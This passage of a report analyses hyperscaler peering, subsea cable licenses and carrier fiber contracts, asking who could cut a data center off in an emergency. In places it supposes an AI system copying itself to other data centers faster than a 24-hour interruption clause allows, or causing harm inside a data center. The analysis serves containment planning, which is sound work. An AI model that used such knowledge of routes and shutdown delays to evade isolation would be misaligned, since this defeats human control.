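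The other three companies haven't followed Google.

| Company | Peering across exchanges | Private interconnects |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No new peers; existing sessions continued as of September 2025 | 100 Gbps ports, for networks with more than 10 Gbps of Google traffic |
| Microsoft | Accepts requests | At least 2 Gbps of traffic in North America and Europe, or 500 megabits per second in Asia-Pacific |
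| Amazon | Accepts requests | Available in some locations, or if a network can't reach Amazon at an exchange |
| Meta | Prefers two-party sessions at every exchange it shares with a network | No published minimum traffic |

Microsoft's *Peering* describes the company's policy as selective but generally open. Microsoft offers private interconnects only to internet providers and network service companies, so a bank or a university would normally have to use an exchange or buy transit. Microsoft has withdrawn from some route servers. Apparently in late 2017, it told its peers at New Zealand's exchanges that it would soon stop announcing routes through the public route servers there. It can't have withdrawn everywhere, since its route-server peers still far outnumbered its direct peers in 2020.

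Amazon's policy comes closest to being the opposite of Google's. In slides from 2026, AWS calls its approach in South Asia "IX-centric", meaning it connects to other networks there mainly through exchanges. AWS has nearly half a terabit per second of capacity at some exchanges. In July 2026, it was still inviting requests for exchange sessions in its entry in PeeringDB, a database where networks publish their connection details.

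Meta reserves the right to end any peering at any time, with or without notice. An exchange member can therefore lose Meta's routes without the exchange operator doing anything.

### Exchange traffic and dependence on exchanges

Traffic has grown at many exchanges during the same years. LINX, which runs exchanges in London and Manchester, told Luciani and Souter that average daily traffic on its main London network rose 54% between 2021 and 2025, or about 11% a year. Traffic on its second London network rose only 13%, but in Manchester it more than quadrupled. LINX's membership grew only 2%, so most of the growth came from members sending more traffic.

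Traffic is flatter at the other large European exchanges, and Luciani and Souter describe something like a stalemate at AMS-IX and at DE-CIX in Frankfurt. They argue that the peering market is changing rather than shrinking. Both work with Namex, an exchange in Rome, so they have an interest in that conclusion. But they concede that LINX and Namex know from their members that total traffic on private interconnects is "much, much greater" than on the exchanges' public switches.

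A hyperscaler can send more traffic across internet exchanges while depending on them less. Suppose a cloud company sends 100 Gbps to networks in one city, 20 Gbps of it across the exchange. Four years later it sends 250 Gbps, with 31 Gbps across the exchange. The company's exchange traffic has grown by 55%, but the exchange's share of its traffic to those networks has fallen from 20% to about 12%.

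Something like this is probably happening with Google. It won't add exchange peers, and it moves larger networks to private links. Bhatia guesses that the two biggest mobile companies and a few other networks with private links account for all but a low single-digit percentage of Google's traffic in India. If so, leaving every Indian exchange would affect little of Google's traffic there, though some users would notice.

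There is much less evidence for the other three. Microsoft's split is from a single year, so it can't show a trend. Meta's exchange ports total at least 50 terabits per second (Tbps), including 7.2 Tbps from four ports at one exchange, judging by PeeringDB's *Meta* entry from August 2026. Meta puts its total traffic at more than 100 Tbps. Ports rarely run full, so these numbers don't show what share of Meta's traffic the exchanges carry, but Meta would be unlikely to keep so much capacity at exchanges if it were abandoning them.

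The hyperscalers also helped exchanges grow. *Global Internet public peering capacity of interconnection* (Loye, Mouysset and colleagues, 2022) adds up the capacity of the exchange ports that networks listed in PeeringDB. The total grew by about 361 Gbps a day until February 2020, then by about 671 Gbps a day until the end of 2021, as the pandemic kept people at home. Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft were among the networks best placed to send traffic through exchanges at the start of 2020.

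Large networks began moving away from exchanges before Google's policy. *Shaping the Internet* found that between 2008 and 2016 the largest and most central networks gradually moved away from peering at exchanges, while small networks took it up. Over the same period, the share of traced paths that crossed an exchange rose from about 6% to about 20%, though the study did not measure how much traffic those paths carried.

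### Where the traffic goes when a connection fails

In the early and mid-1990s, internet providers in the United States connected mainly at two exchanges, MAE-East and MAE-West. Luciani and Souter say that the switches of the time couldn't reliably handle the growing traffic. Networks moved to private cables inside data centers, and both exchanges eventually closed. Data center companies later opened their own exchanges but kept many of them small because they earned more from private cables.

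That move took years, but in a sudden failure, traffic can use only existing links, which may be far away. Schwartz says that losing a single peering connection has often pushed Google's traffic to another metropolitan area or even another continent. For one cloud customer in Latin America, the delay rose from about 80 to about 350 milliseconds. The connection still worked, but it would have felt slow to anyone working remotely.

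Sometimes the backup path doesn't work at all. Many companies use firewalls that track the connections they have opened and reject replies to connections opened by another firewall. When Google moved such a company's traffic to a link in another city, the firewall there dropped it, even though a map of BGP routes would show the company as reachable.

Private links can fail too, but their owners usually keep more capacity in reserve. Microsoft expects its private peers to upgrade a link when peak traffic exceeds half its capacity, and to keep separate capacity in each metropolitan area. If two equal links each run at no more than 50%, either one can carry all the traffic when the other fails. An exchange port can also back up a private link, but only up to the port's spare capacity.

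Losing one exchange would therefore do the most harm to small networks that have no private link nearby and only a low-capacity connection to a transit carrier. Large access providers would mostly keep their private connections to the hyperscalers, as long as the building stayed open.

### Networks that still need an exchange

A private cable to every network would be neither practical nor affordable, as Luciani and Souter point out, so small providers still depend on their exchange ports. They usually need some transit too. *Shaping the Internet* estimated that a network that joined every exchange and peered with all the networks there except the Tier-1 carriers could reach only about 70% of the addresses those carriers reach. That figure barely changed between 2008 and 2016, although the number of exchanges tripled.

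Exchanges are especially important in some countries outside Europe and North America. IX.br in São Paulo has more than 1,700 members and peaks above 40 Tbps. Santiago's main exchange carries more than 12 Tbps in a country of about 20 million people. South Africa's NAPAfrica peaks above 5.6 Tbps and charges no port or membership fees, and an exchange in Lagos now carries more than 1 Tbps. Closing one of these exchanges could slow a large part of a country's traffic, including traffic between local networks that doesn't involve a hyperscaler.

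Hanna Kreitem of the Internet Society argues in *The Peering Disconnect* (2026) that high traffic thresholds help big providers and hurt their smaller competitors. A provider that can't get a private link has to buy transit or peer at a distant exchange, which costs more and may be slower. Traffic between two networks in Lusaka might travel about 12,000 kilometers to Amsterdam even if the networks are across the street from each other. Kreitem also warns that sending more traffic through a few large companies makes shutdowns easier.

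Google's answer is its Verified Peering Provider program, which recommends providers with at least two private links to Google in one metropolitan area and gives a higher rating to those with at least four links across two areas. A small network can buy its connection to Google from one of these providers. Bhatia objects that this just passes the congestion problem to another company, because a small network can't tell how much spare capacity the provider has.

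Exchange operators can join the program only if they route the traffic through a network of their own, rather than just running a switch. DE-CIX became a top-rated provider and by October 2025 offered the service at its exchanges in New York, Dallas, Chicago and Phoenix (DE-CIX, 2025). In Australia, the exchange operator IAA now passes Google's routes to members of NSW-IX through its own network, with an initial capacity of 200 Gbps, according to *Optimising your connectivity as a Google Verified Peering Provider (VPP)*.

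This gives the exchange operator a new kind of control. On an ordinary exchange, two members with their own BGP session decide which routes to give each other. IAA stands between Google and the members that use its service, so it could withdraw Google's routes from all of them at once. Those members would then need a transit carrier to reach Google. Networks with private links to Google, which exchange the most traffic with it, wouldn't be affected.

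## Subsea cables and their licenses

An exchange connects networks that have already reached the same city. Between continents, about 99% of data travels by subsea cable, according to *Inside Petal* (Rivera Hartling, Pecci and Mitchell, 2026). The hyperscalers are now the main users of these cables and build many of them, which takes business and control away from carriers. But every cable still needs a landing station where it comes ashore and, in the United States, a government license.

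### The parts of a cable and who controls them

A subsea cable contains pairs of optical fibers, with one fiber in each pair for each direction. Repeaters along the seabed amplify the light. On the coast, a landing station connects the undersea fibers to fibers on land. Submarine line terminal equipment ("terminal equipment") converts light from the cable into electrical signals for land networks, and outgoing signals into light.

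Operators used to keep terminal equipment in the landing station. According to the FCC (2025), the equipment for newer cables may be in a data center farther inland, and staff can manage it remotely. The company that runs the landing station may therefore have no control over the signals that pass through it.

Several companies can share a cable by owning different fiber pairs. Meta and Google both use the Pacific Light Cable Network (PLCN). The U.S. Department of Justice's *National Security Agreement* with Meta describes one pair between the United States and the Philippines owned by a Meta subsidiary, and four pairs owned by another investor, PLDC. The investors settle some matters by executive committee vote.

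The owner of a fiber pair can also lease it dark, meaning without terminal equipment, to a company that installs its own. That company can then lease part of the fiber's capacity to others. The FCC notes that a single fiber may end up with many sets of terminal equipment. If Meta leased half of a fiber's capacity to a carrier with its own equipment, the carrier could turn off its own signals but not Meta's, while Meta could disconnect the fiber and stop both.

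| Part of the cable | Who may control it | Traffic that the controller can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal equipment | The fiber's owner, or a company that leases capacity on it | The signals that the equipment handles |
| Fiber pair | The pair's owner | Everything on the pair |
| Landing station | One of the cable's owners, or a local landing partner | Potentially everything that comes ashore there |
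| Network operations center | The operator that the owners choose | Potentially the whole cable |

A landing partner is a local company that brings a cable ashore for its owners. The Amitié cable, for example, connects the United States with Britain and France. Meta, Microsoft and two telecoms companies hold its US license. Its landing partner in France is Orange, the country's former telephone monopoly, which oversees its part of the cable, runs and maintains the landing station, and provides the land infrastructure for all the partners.

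Companies in a consortium share the cost of a cable and the decisions about it. Meta leads the consortium behind 2Africa, a 45,000-kilometer system around Africa, with partners that include Orange, Vodafone and Telecom Egypt. Meta's *Connecting Africa and the World* (2025) reports that building the system involved 50 jurisdictions and that local partners helped with landings and permits.

Meta is planning an even longer system by itself, Project Waterworth, which will run more than 31,000 miles (about 50,000 kilometers) and connect five continents. It will be only the third cable that Meta owns alone, according to the research firm TeleGeography, cited in *Meta is building one of the world's biggest undersea cable networks* (LaForge, 2026). As sole owner, Meta won't need other investors to agree on how to run Waterworth, but it will still need permission to land the cable in each country.

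### Who uses international bandwidth

Carriers accounted for most of the demand for international bandwidth as recently as 2016. By 2024, content and cloud networks accounted for almost three quarters of it, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made up most of that share. On the trans-Atlantic, trans-Pacific and intra-Asian routes, content and cloud networks accounted for at least 80% (Mauldin 2025, *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps*, using TeleGeography data).

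Carriers still led on a few smaller routes, including those from Europe to East Asia and to sub-Saharan Africa. Their lead is shrinking because demand from content and cloud companies is growing faster than other demand on every group of routes TeleGeography tracks.

The percentages refer to used bandwidth, the capacity that networks have put into service. They don't show who owns that capacity or who could interrupt it. TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026) lists a typical price of $12,000 a month in 2024 for a 100-gigabit-per-second channel between Miami and São Paulo. If Microsoft rented one from a carrier, the channel would count as a cloud company's bandwidth, even though the carrier would run the equipment that sends light through the fiber and could switch the channel off. If a carrier leased fiber on a cable that Google owned, that bandwidth would count as the carrier's.

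The figures also combine private backbones with the public internet. TeleGeography counted 1,835 terabits per second (Tbps) of international internet bandwidth in 2025, less than a third of the 6,400 Tbps of total bandwidth used in 2024. Most of the difference is probably private networks, where carriers have no routes to withdraw.

Ownership is moving in the same direction as use. TeleGeography expects cables entering service between 2025 and 2027 to cost more than $14 billion in total. The trans-Pacific route has the largest share, over $3 billion, and Google or Meta leads several of the new cable projects there.

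### Petal and its French landing

On September 21, 2026, Meta announced Petal, a cable of about 7,000 kilometers between the United States and France. Meta expects it to enter service in 2029 and to carry 1,000 Tbps, twice as much as Anjana, its newest transatlantic cable. Meta is working on Petal with two Japanese manufacturers, NEC and Sumitomo Electric.

Most fibers have a single core, the part of the glass that carries the light. Petal will have 24 pairs of fibers with two cores each, equivalent to 48 ordinary pairs. Anjana has 24 ordinary pairs, so each pair of cores carries about 21 Tbps on either cable, and Petal's extra capacity comes from having twice as many cores. Meta could instead have used 48 ordinary pairs or sent light over a wider range of wavelengths.

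Building one cable costs less in materials than building two, but it also puts more traffic in one place. Marea, Meta's first transatlantic cable, has less than a fifth of Petal's planned capacity, and Meta shares it with Microsoft and the telecoms company Telxius. If Petal ran close to full, Meta would struggle to move all of Petal's traffic to Anjana, Amitié and Marea, which will carry their own traffic.

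Rivera Hartling and colleagues describe Orange's role in Petal as supporting the French landing, and LaForge reports that Orange is handling the landing on the Atlantic coast. If the arrangement resembles Amitié's, Orange's staff will run the landing station. Orange might then be able to interrupt the cable without Meta's help, which would give it leverage over this one route.

A cable license would be much weaker leverage over a data center. Meta's Marea and Anjana cables land in Spain, so traffic for France could cross the Atlantic on one of them and continue over land. Copying data between data centers would slow down if those cables were busy, but the data centers at both ends would stay connected.

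### Google's rings around the Americas

In August 2026, Google announced Americas Connect, which consists of three new cables and a new branch of an existing cable, Firmina. *Google unveils three new subsea cables across the Americas* (Mitchell, 2026) lists the routes.

| Cable | Places it will connect |
|---|---|
| Alisios | Chile, Panama and the Dominican Republic |
| Canoa | The Dominican Republic and Bermuda |
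| OlaLuz | The Dominican Republic and Florida |
| New Firmina branch | The Dominican Republic and the main Firmina cable |

Together with Google's earlier cables, these routes will form rings between Chile and Panama and between the Dominican Republic and the US East Coast. Another link will run from Panama to the US West Coast, and Canoa will connect to two cables that continue to Europe.

Traffic can go either way around a ring. If one side of the Chile–Panama ring fails, data traveling from Google's cloud region in Chile to its region in Virginia can reach Panama by the other side. From there it can continue through the Dominican Republic, or go to the US West Coast and cross the country on land. Google's traffic software would switch paths whatever the cause of the failure, as it would for cables on land.

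The rings protect less well against a government that controls a country where many cables meet. All three new cables and the Firmina branch land in the Dominican Republic. If its government ordered every landing there shut down, Google would lose the whole Caribbean route. The route from Panama to the US West Coast would remain, so Chile would still have a connection to the United States, though perhaps a slower and busier one.

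Neither Google nor the Dominican government has suggested anything of the kind. President Abinader welcomed the project, and a country that wants to attract cables has good reason not to threaten them.

### What a US landing license covers

The Cable Landing License Act of 1921 bars anyone from landing or operating a cable between the United States and another country without a license. To promote US security, the president can refuse a license, or revoke one after notice and a hearing. In 1954, President Eisenhower delegated these powers to the FCC, which needs the State Department's approval to grant or revoke a license. Licenses last 25 years.

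The FCC consults Team Telecom about national security. Team Telecom is a committee of federal agencies led by the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense, and it often negotiates a security agreement with the cable's owners. The FCC then makes compliance with the agreement a condition of the license.

A company needs a license if it owns at least 5% of a cable and uses the cable's US landing points, or if it controls a US landing station. A company that only owns the station's building no longer needs one. The FCC made that change in August 2025. *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (FCC, 2025) calls the update that included it the first major one to the agency's cable rules since 2001. Some of the new rules took effect in November 2025 and the rest on July 8, 2026, according to *The Office of International Affairs Provides Filing Instructions* (FCC,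 2026).

In the 2025 update, the FCC also decided that a cable system legally includes its terminal equipment, even when that equipment is in an inland data center. Some companies wanted the system to end at the frame where undersea fibers meet land fibers, which would have excluded the terminal equipment. Microsoft argued that terminal equipment is part of the land network, but it also said that the FCC's definition matched existing security agreements.

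At first, owning terminal equipment did not by itself require a license. Team Telecom saw this as a gap because a company controlled by a hostile government could lease dark fiber on someone else's cable, light it with its own equipment and have almost the same connection as a cable owner, without any review.

The FCC closed that gap on June 25, 2026. Companies that own or operate terminal equipment on a cable landing in the United States now need a license, but most don't have to apply for one. The law firm Akin's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* (2026) explains that the FCC grants a blanket license to all of them except those that fail its tests. The main exclusions are companies controlled by a foreign adversary and those with a record of certain offenses, such as fraud.

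A carrier that leases a dark fiber pair on one of Google's cables and lights it would normally get a license automatically. The license comes with eight standard conditions, including a plan for managing security risks and a clause that lets the FCC revoke the license. None of the eight conditions Akin lists requires the carrier to be able to shut down its signals on request.

The FCC published the new rules on July 27 but delayed several sections indefinitely, and Akin says most of the rules must wait for approval by the White House budget office. The trade group INCOMPAS (2026) complained in August that the FCC had acted too soon. In 2025 the FCC had promised to collect information about who owns terminal equipment before deciding how to regulate it, and it still hadn't done so. If INCOMPAS is right, the government might not know whom to contact about a particular fiber.

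### How quickly the government can revoke a license

The government has the most power over a cable before it starts carrying traffic. PLCN's owners originally wanted to connect the United States with Hong Kong as well as Taiwan and the Philippines. Government agencies recommended refusing the Hong Kong part, and the owners withdrew the application in August 2020 (FCC 2022). Google and Meta then applied for a license that left out Hong Kong. Meta's security agreement doesn't permit anyone to operate the four PLDC fiber pairs, so a single cable can contain both fibers in use and fibers that the license keeps dark.

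Meta's Anjana cable is a milder example. Meta applied for a license in April 2023 and was still negotiating a final security agreement in December 2025, but the FCC (2025) let the cable start service under a temporary authorization based on a provisional agreement.

Revoking a working cable's license takes longer than most emergencies would allow. Under the 2025 rules, the FCC normally has to tell the owner in writing what is wrong, give it a chance to fix the problem, and consider its written arguments. The FCC doesn't have to offer a chance to fix the problem if the owner broke the rules on purpose or if public safety requires faster action. Even then, the State Department has to approve the revocation, and the owner must get notice and a hearing, which can be in writing.

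Even a completed revocation would only make operating the cable illegal, not shut it off. The government would have to rely on the owner to obey or enforce the law itself. That enforcement can be mild. When the license for AmeriCan-1, a cable between Seattle and Vancouver, had expired, the FCC investigated possible violations of the 1921 act. SubTel Forum (2026) reports that the case against Zayo, one of the companies involved, ended with a compliance program and a share in a $45,000 payment. The FCC would probably treat a dangerous cable more severely than a paperwork failure like this one.

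### The duty to be able to interrupt traffic

In an emergency, the security agreements are more useful to the government than the power to revoke a license, because they require companies to be able to interrupt traffic. Google accepted one in October 2021 for Grace Hopper, its cable from the United States to Britain and Spain. *Petition to Adopt Conditions to Authorization and License* (2021), from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecoms agency, includes the agreement's requirement that Google be able to "promptly and effectively interrupt, in whole or in part, traffic" between the United States and the cable's foreign ends. Google must also ensure that the cable's operations center can suspend the light signal.

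Meta, Microsoft and the other license holders for Amitié made the same promise six months earlier, as NTIA's 2021 petition of the same title for that cable shows. The carrier AT&T accepted almost identical wording in its *Letter of Assurances* (2020) for Americas I, an older cable between Florida and the US Virgin Islands, so the clause isn't aimed at hyperscalers.

These promises require the owners to have a way to stop traffic, but don't give Homeland Security a general right to order them to use it. The Google and Amitié letters refer separately to interruptions required by "lawful U.S. process", and allow the companies to say publicly that they received such an order. The order would need some other legal basis.

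None of the three letters defines "promptly" in hours, but Meta's agreement for PLCN requires Meta to be able to interrupt its US–Philippines traffic within 24 hours of notice. The clause doesn't specify who must give the notice or on what legal basis. Twenty-four hours may be fast enough in a slowly developing dispute with a foreign government, but an AI system copying itself to other data centers could finish long before then.

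Americas I belongs to a consortium, but in its letter AT&T alone promised to be able to suspend the signal for the entire cable. The government could therefore interrupt the other members' traffic through AT&T, without their cooperation. If one company runs Amitié's operations center, an order to that company might likewise stop the traffic of Meta, Microsoft and the others. When a cable has a single owner, the government has no other company to go through, unless a landing partner runs the US station.

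Government agencies still sign security agreements for new cables, such as one from November 2025 with Google and a company called Starfish (FCC, 2026). But the 2026 rules may make such agreements less common. Until now, the FCC has referred every cable application to Team Telecom for review. Under the new rules, experienced applicants that meet ten security standards can usually skip that review, although Team Telecom has 30 days to object.

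According to Akin's summary, the ten standards cover matters such as ownership, equipment, incident reports and inspections, but don't mention an ability to interrupt traffic. To qualify initially, applicants must already hold a license with a security agreement, but that agreement may apply only to an older cable. A future Google or Meta cable could therefore come into service without a duty to maintain this ability, unless the FCC adds one elsewhere. The FCC could still do so, as it is now asking for comments on what other conditions to attach to cable licenses.

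### The first hour of an emergency

If the US government decided that a Meta data center in Virginia must stop sending data to Europe, the security agreements would help. Homeland Security could reach a contact at Meta at any hour, and it should already have maps of the cables and lists of their equipment. Meta would also have a tested or at least promised way to interrupt each cable that had such an agreement.

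The rest would depend on a legal order and on Meta's staff. If Meta agreed with the government, it could probably act within the hour, but it could also isolate the data center more precisely through its own routers. Because a cable carries traffic for many data centers and users, interrupting it even "in part" might stop thousands of unrelated transfers while Meta's software rerouted the Virginia data over another cable.

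To stop that, the government would need to cover every cable Meta could use, but each license and agreement covers only one. Salgado, writing for the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, criticizes Washington's "cable-by-cable approach" for treating even harmless projects as threats. Salgado is concerned about investment, but the approach would also be awkward in an emergency. Cuts in the Red Sea in 2025 damaged several cables, and Microsoft still kept its traffic moving between Europe and Asia.

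A landing license mostly gives the government power over a cable's owner, and only occasionally lets it act without the owner's cooperation. If Meta refused to cooperate, the license would help very little in the first hour. The government could begin revocation proceedings, which would take far longer, or turn to another company that controlled part of a cable. Orange might be able to stop Petal in France, but it doesn't answer to the FCC for its work there.

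Subsea cables also matter only for traffic that crosses the sea. If every transatlantic and transpacific cable were out of service, the Virginia data center could still exchange data with users and other data centers across the United States, Canada and Mexico over land fiber. If Australia lost every international cable, Amazon's Sydney data centers would be cut off from the company's other regions and from foreign users, but anyone in Australia with a land connection could still reach them.

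## What carriers still control

Carriers often own the land fiber that connects a data center. They may have lost control of the hyperscalers' routes, but they still own cables that those routes depend on and serve many of the users at the other end. This is the best reason to doubt that carriers have lost their leverage.

### What Lumen sells

Lumen, a carrier based in Louisiana, has one of the largest fiber networks in the United States. It had more than 340,000 miles of cable routes at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with US securities regulators. In 2017 Lumen bought Level 3, which was one of only two networks that ranked above Google in the 2020 study of reachability without large carriers.

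Lumen sells custom networks to large buyers under the name Private Connectivity Fabric. Narcisi (2026) reports in *Lumen CEO* that the company signed another $700 million of these contracts in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the total to more than $13.5 billion. That is more than Lumen's entire 2025 revenue of $12.4 billion, although Lumen will earn the money over many years. TeleGeography notes that Lumen has publicized big deals with Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft for fiber within and between cities. The total also includes contracts with social platforms, AI companies and neoclouds, which are newer companies that rent out AI computing (Lumen, 2026).

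Lumen offers these customers dark fiber and space in its conduits, the underground ducts that protect cables. It also designs their networks and sometimes manages them. A company keeps much more control if it rents only conduit space and installs its own cable than if it has Lumen manage its network.

Carriers often sell dark fiber through an indefeasible right of use (IRU), which gives the buyer exclusive use of particular strands for a long period, typically 20 years at Lumen. AT&T introduced IRUs in the 1960s to give other companies access to undersea cables, according to IMLA (2020), an association of lawyers for US local governments. A buyer can also get an IRU for capacity on fiber that the carrier lights.

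In 2002, the phone company MCI agreed to pay a single fee of $575,000 to use six fibers around Baltimore for 20 years, according to an opinion by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York. A separate agreement covered maintenance.

Lumen's new customers also pay a lot in advance. Its deferred revenue, money received for services it hasn't yet delivered, grew by $230 million in 2023, $1.8 billion in 2024 and $2.7 billion in 2025. Advance payments for its private networks help Lumen pay for construction.

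Little of this money has reached Lumen's reported sales so far. Leases and government subsidies together brought in about $1.1 billion in 2025, according to Lumen's *Note 4 — Revenue Recognition*. But lease and subsidy revenue from the product group that includes dark fiber and conduit rose by about a quarter in a year, from $657 million to $825 million.

### What Lumen keeps

The *Glossary* from Vast Networks, which sells fiber, explains that the provider can't revoke an IRU for its own convenience. But the provider usually still marks the cable's location for anyone planning to dig nearby, repairs cuts and maintains the route.

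The carrier may also decide where the cable goes. FiberLight's *Attachment D Dark Fiber Lease and Colocation Product Rider* (2023), its standard terms for leasing dark fiber, gives FiberLight "absolute discretion" over the route and the position of the manholes. A hyperscaler with a billion-dollar order can presumably negotiate more say over both.

On long routes, the light needs amplifying at intervals, and carriers put the equipment in small buildings, or huts, along the way. Lumen's contracts with the hyperscalers aren't public, but an older contract suggests that the carrier controls these huts. Under Level 3's *Cost Sharing and IRU Agreement* (1998) with Internext, the system that Level 3 planned to build included the sites for amplifiers and for regenerators, which rebuild signals too distorted to amplify. A customer could therefore own the equipment that lights its fiber but keep it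 in the carrier's building, much as a subsea cable's owner may rely on a landing partner's station.

| What the carrier sells | What the carrier keeps | How it could stop the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Duct space | The duct and the rights to the land | Only by interfering with the customer's own cable |
| Dark fiber | The cable, and usually the huts and repair crews | By sending staff to disconnect the strand |
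| Lit capacity | All of that, plus the optical equipment | By turning off the signal remotely |
| Transit | Control of the routes, and sometimes the cable | By withdrawing routes remotely |

Lumen itself leases a substantial part of its fiber network from other communications companies, and some of its cables cross land owned by cities, railways and utilities. Many of its permits for that land will expire within five to ten years unless the owners renew them. A private backbone can therefore run through a strand that Google leases from Lumen, in a cable that Lumen leases from another company, on land owned by a railway that could refuse to renew the permit.

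### Whether Lumen could disconnect a hyperscaler

Lumen's staff could disconnect a strand, but doing so would normally break Lumen's contract. Fiber contracts do allow termination in some cases. For example, the City of Everett's *Fiber Optic Cable Master License Agreement* lets one party end the agreement by written notice after the other defaults. But a customer that has paid years in advance is unlikely to default by missing a payment, and an AI system causing harm inside the customer's data center wouldn't obviously count as a default.

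A carrier's bankruptcy could weaken the customer's position. The carrier may want to get out of the deal, because the customer has usually paid already and its strands bring in little new income. The National Law Review describes a 2006 case involving WorldCom, in which the court held that the holder of an IRU had a property right that stayed with the fibers. The court didn't decide whether a bankrupt carrier could reject such a contract. That question matters to Lumen's customers because Lumen had $17.8 billion of debt at the end of 2025, although it has since repaid more than $4.8 billion. A bankruptcy case is far too slow, however, to stop traffic in an emergency.

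If Lumen decided to act, it would first have to find the right strands. Its records should show which ones each customer uses. Qwest, which Lumen bought in 2011, sold the phone company GTE exclusive rights to 24 dark fibers under a contract that called for the companies to identify the specific fibers. Similarly, FiberLight ends each customer's fibers at a panel or other fixed point.

Those records wouldn't show which data center's traffic was on a strand. Suppose Google leases a strand from Lumen between two cities, leases the next stretch from another carrier and owns the last stretch to a campus. Lumen knows where its own stretch ends but may not know where the traffic goes next. Google's software can also move traffic for a different data center onto the strand within seconds.

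Brian Washburn, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, makes a similar point about Google's Pacific cables in IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscalers Dominance of Subsea Cable Capacity to Increase in the AI Era*. He says carriers can't see traffic on private dark fiber, and their usual traffic estimates don't include it. Matt Walker, an analyst at MTN Consulting, adds that the hyperscalers don't share their traffic data.

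Lumen could more easily identify a strand that ran all the way into the campus, because it would have had to connect the strand there. It could then cut off that site if the hyperscaler had no other route in.

Suppose the campus has four fiber routes, each able to carry 100 terabits per second, and normally exchanges 220 terabits per second over them. The hyperscaler leases two of the routes from Lumen, leases one from another carrier and owns the fourth. If Lumen disconnected both of its routes, the campus would have 200 terabits per second left. Traffic software like Google's would delay the least urgent 20 and carry the rest. The campus would be cut off completely only if both carriers and the hyperscaler disconnected their routes. If Lumen instead supplied three of the routes and disconnected them all, more than half of the traffic would have to wait, but the campus would still be connected.

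Physical routes may be less independent than they appear in the contracts. FiberLight can lease part of a customer's route from another company instead of building it, as Lumen does with part of its own network. So two strands from different suppliers could run through the same cable. The cable's owner might be able to interrupt both, but would probably know even less about whose traffic they carried.

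A carrier could also cause trouble by no longer repairing damaged fiber. A hyperscaler would slowly lose its spare routes, and the next accident could disrupt important traffic. This might be an effective threat in a long dispute, but it would be too slow to isolate a data center the same day.

Lumen has strong commercial reasons not to do any of this. Its revenue fell 12% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, mostly because it had sold its home fiber business. Over the same period, revenue from the services it expects to grow rose 10% to $1.28 billion. *Lumen CFO expects up to $1.5 billion from legacy copper* (Estrada, 2026) attributes that growth to AI demand and private network deals. Microsoft, one of Lumen's big fiber customers, has also agreed that its sales staff will help sell Lumen's services.

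Lumen also lists hyperscalers as competitors in its annual report, and warns that some have built infrastructure that makes them less reliant on its network. If Lumen disconnected one hyperscaler, the others would probably build or lease alternatives faster.

Lumen is also giving up much of its control over the last link to users. AT&T bought Lumen's home fiber business in 11 states for $5.75 billion in February 2026, and Lumen plans to shut about a quarter of its copper network by the end of 2027. It expects the recovered copper to bring in $1 billion to $1.5 billion over five years. Lumen is keeping the long-distance fiber that hyperscalers want to lease.

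### Deutsche Telekom against Meta

An access provider can have power over a hyperscaler's traffic without owning any of its backbone. Deutsche Telekom, Germany's former telephone monopoly, controls the last part of every path to its own subscribers. It has used this position to charge for direct connections to its network.

Meta paid Deutsche Telekom for direct peering for years, then sought a lower price. When the two companies couldn't agree, Meta stopped paying but kept using the links. In May 2024, the Regional Court of Cologne, ruling at first instance, ordered Meta to pay about €20 million. That September, Meta announced that it was ending the direct peering and would send the traffic through another company's transit network.

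When Meta stopped paying, Deutsche Telekom went to court but didn't cut Meta off, so its subscribers could still use Facebook and Instagram. An access provider that blocks services this popular risks losing customers to its competitors. European Union rules also generally forbid access providers from blocking particular services, with exceptions such as when a law or court order requires it.

Meta's response shows how easily a hyperscaler can replace a direct link. Meta could hand its packets to a transit carrier, which then delivered them to Deutsche Telekom. But the traffic now depended on that carrier and on there being enough capacity between it and Deutsche Telekom. A path like this could become congested even if Meta's backbone had plenty of room.

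Whichever carrier Meta used for the detour, its packets still had to enter Deutsche Telekom's network to reach Deutsche Telekom's subscribers. Obosyan counts access among the important assets that operators retain as hyperscalers take over cables and data centers. IEEE ComSoc likewise says the largest content companies still need carriers' last-mile networks.

If Deutsche Telekom refused Meta's packets on every link, its subscribers would lose Meta's services. But Meta's data centers could still serve people on Vodafone's network in Germany and users in every other country. The data centers could also keep copying data to one another over Meta's backbone.

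To isolate a data center this way, access providers worldwide would have to refuse its traffic. Even then, a program running there could exchange data with a server at another cloud company, because traffic between two large clouds doesn't normally cross a home broadband network. An access provider can protect its own subscribers from a harmful service much more easily than it can contain the service.

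### Cheap transit

Meta could take its traffic elsewhere partly because transit is cheap and many companies sell it. TeleGeography found that prices for 100-gigabit-per-second connections in a group of major cities fell by an average of 12% a year between mid-2022 and mid-2025, or about a third in total. In the most competitive markets, the lowest price was $0.05 a month for each megabit per second. At that rate, a full 100-gigabit connection costs $5,000 a month, which is trivial for a company that builds data centers.

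TeleGeography attributes the fall in prices partly to faster equipment, which makes traffic cheaper to carry and lets carriers charge less and still profit. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that carriers have lost much bargaining power. A better sign of weakness is that more carriers now charge close to the lowest price, so a customer that one carrier drops can buy much the same service from another for about the same money.

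Transit carriers still have traffic to carry, even though prices are low. Arelion's *A connectivity milestone* reports that the company, a Tier-1 carrier formerly called Telia Carrier, took 30 years to reach 100 terabits per second of traffic and two and a half more to reach 200. Cogent Communications (2026), another big transit seller, reported that its revenue fell slightly, from $235.6 million in the second quarter of 2026 to $231.2 million in the third. Cogent also sells other services, so the drop may have had little to do with transit prices.

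Large customers are paying Lumen billions of dollars before it delivers their networks, which suggests that companies with fiber and ducts in the right places have more bargaining power than companies that only sell transit. But a company that can charge a high price can't necessarily stop a data center's traffic. The price depends partly on how easily a customer can find another supplier over weeks or months, while in a sudden cutoff the customer can use only the connections it already has.

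### AI data centers without a global backbone

A neocloud may run only one or two large sites and have no backbone of its own. It then has to rely on other companies for connections that a hyperscaler could provide for itself.

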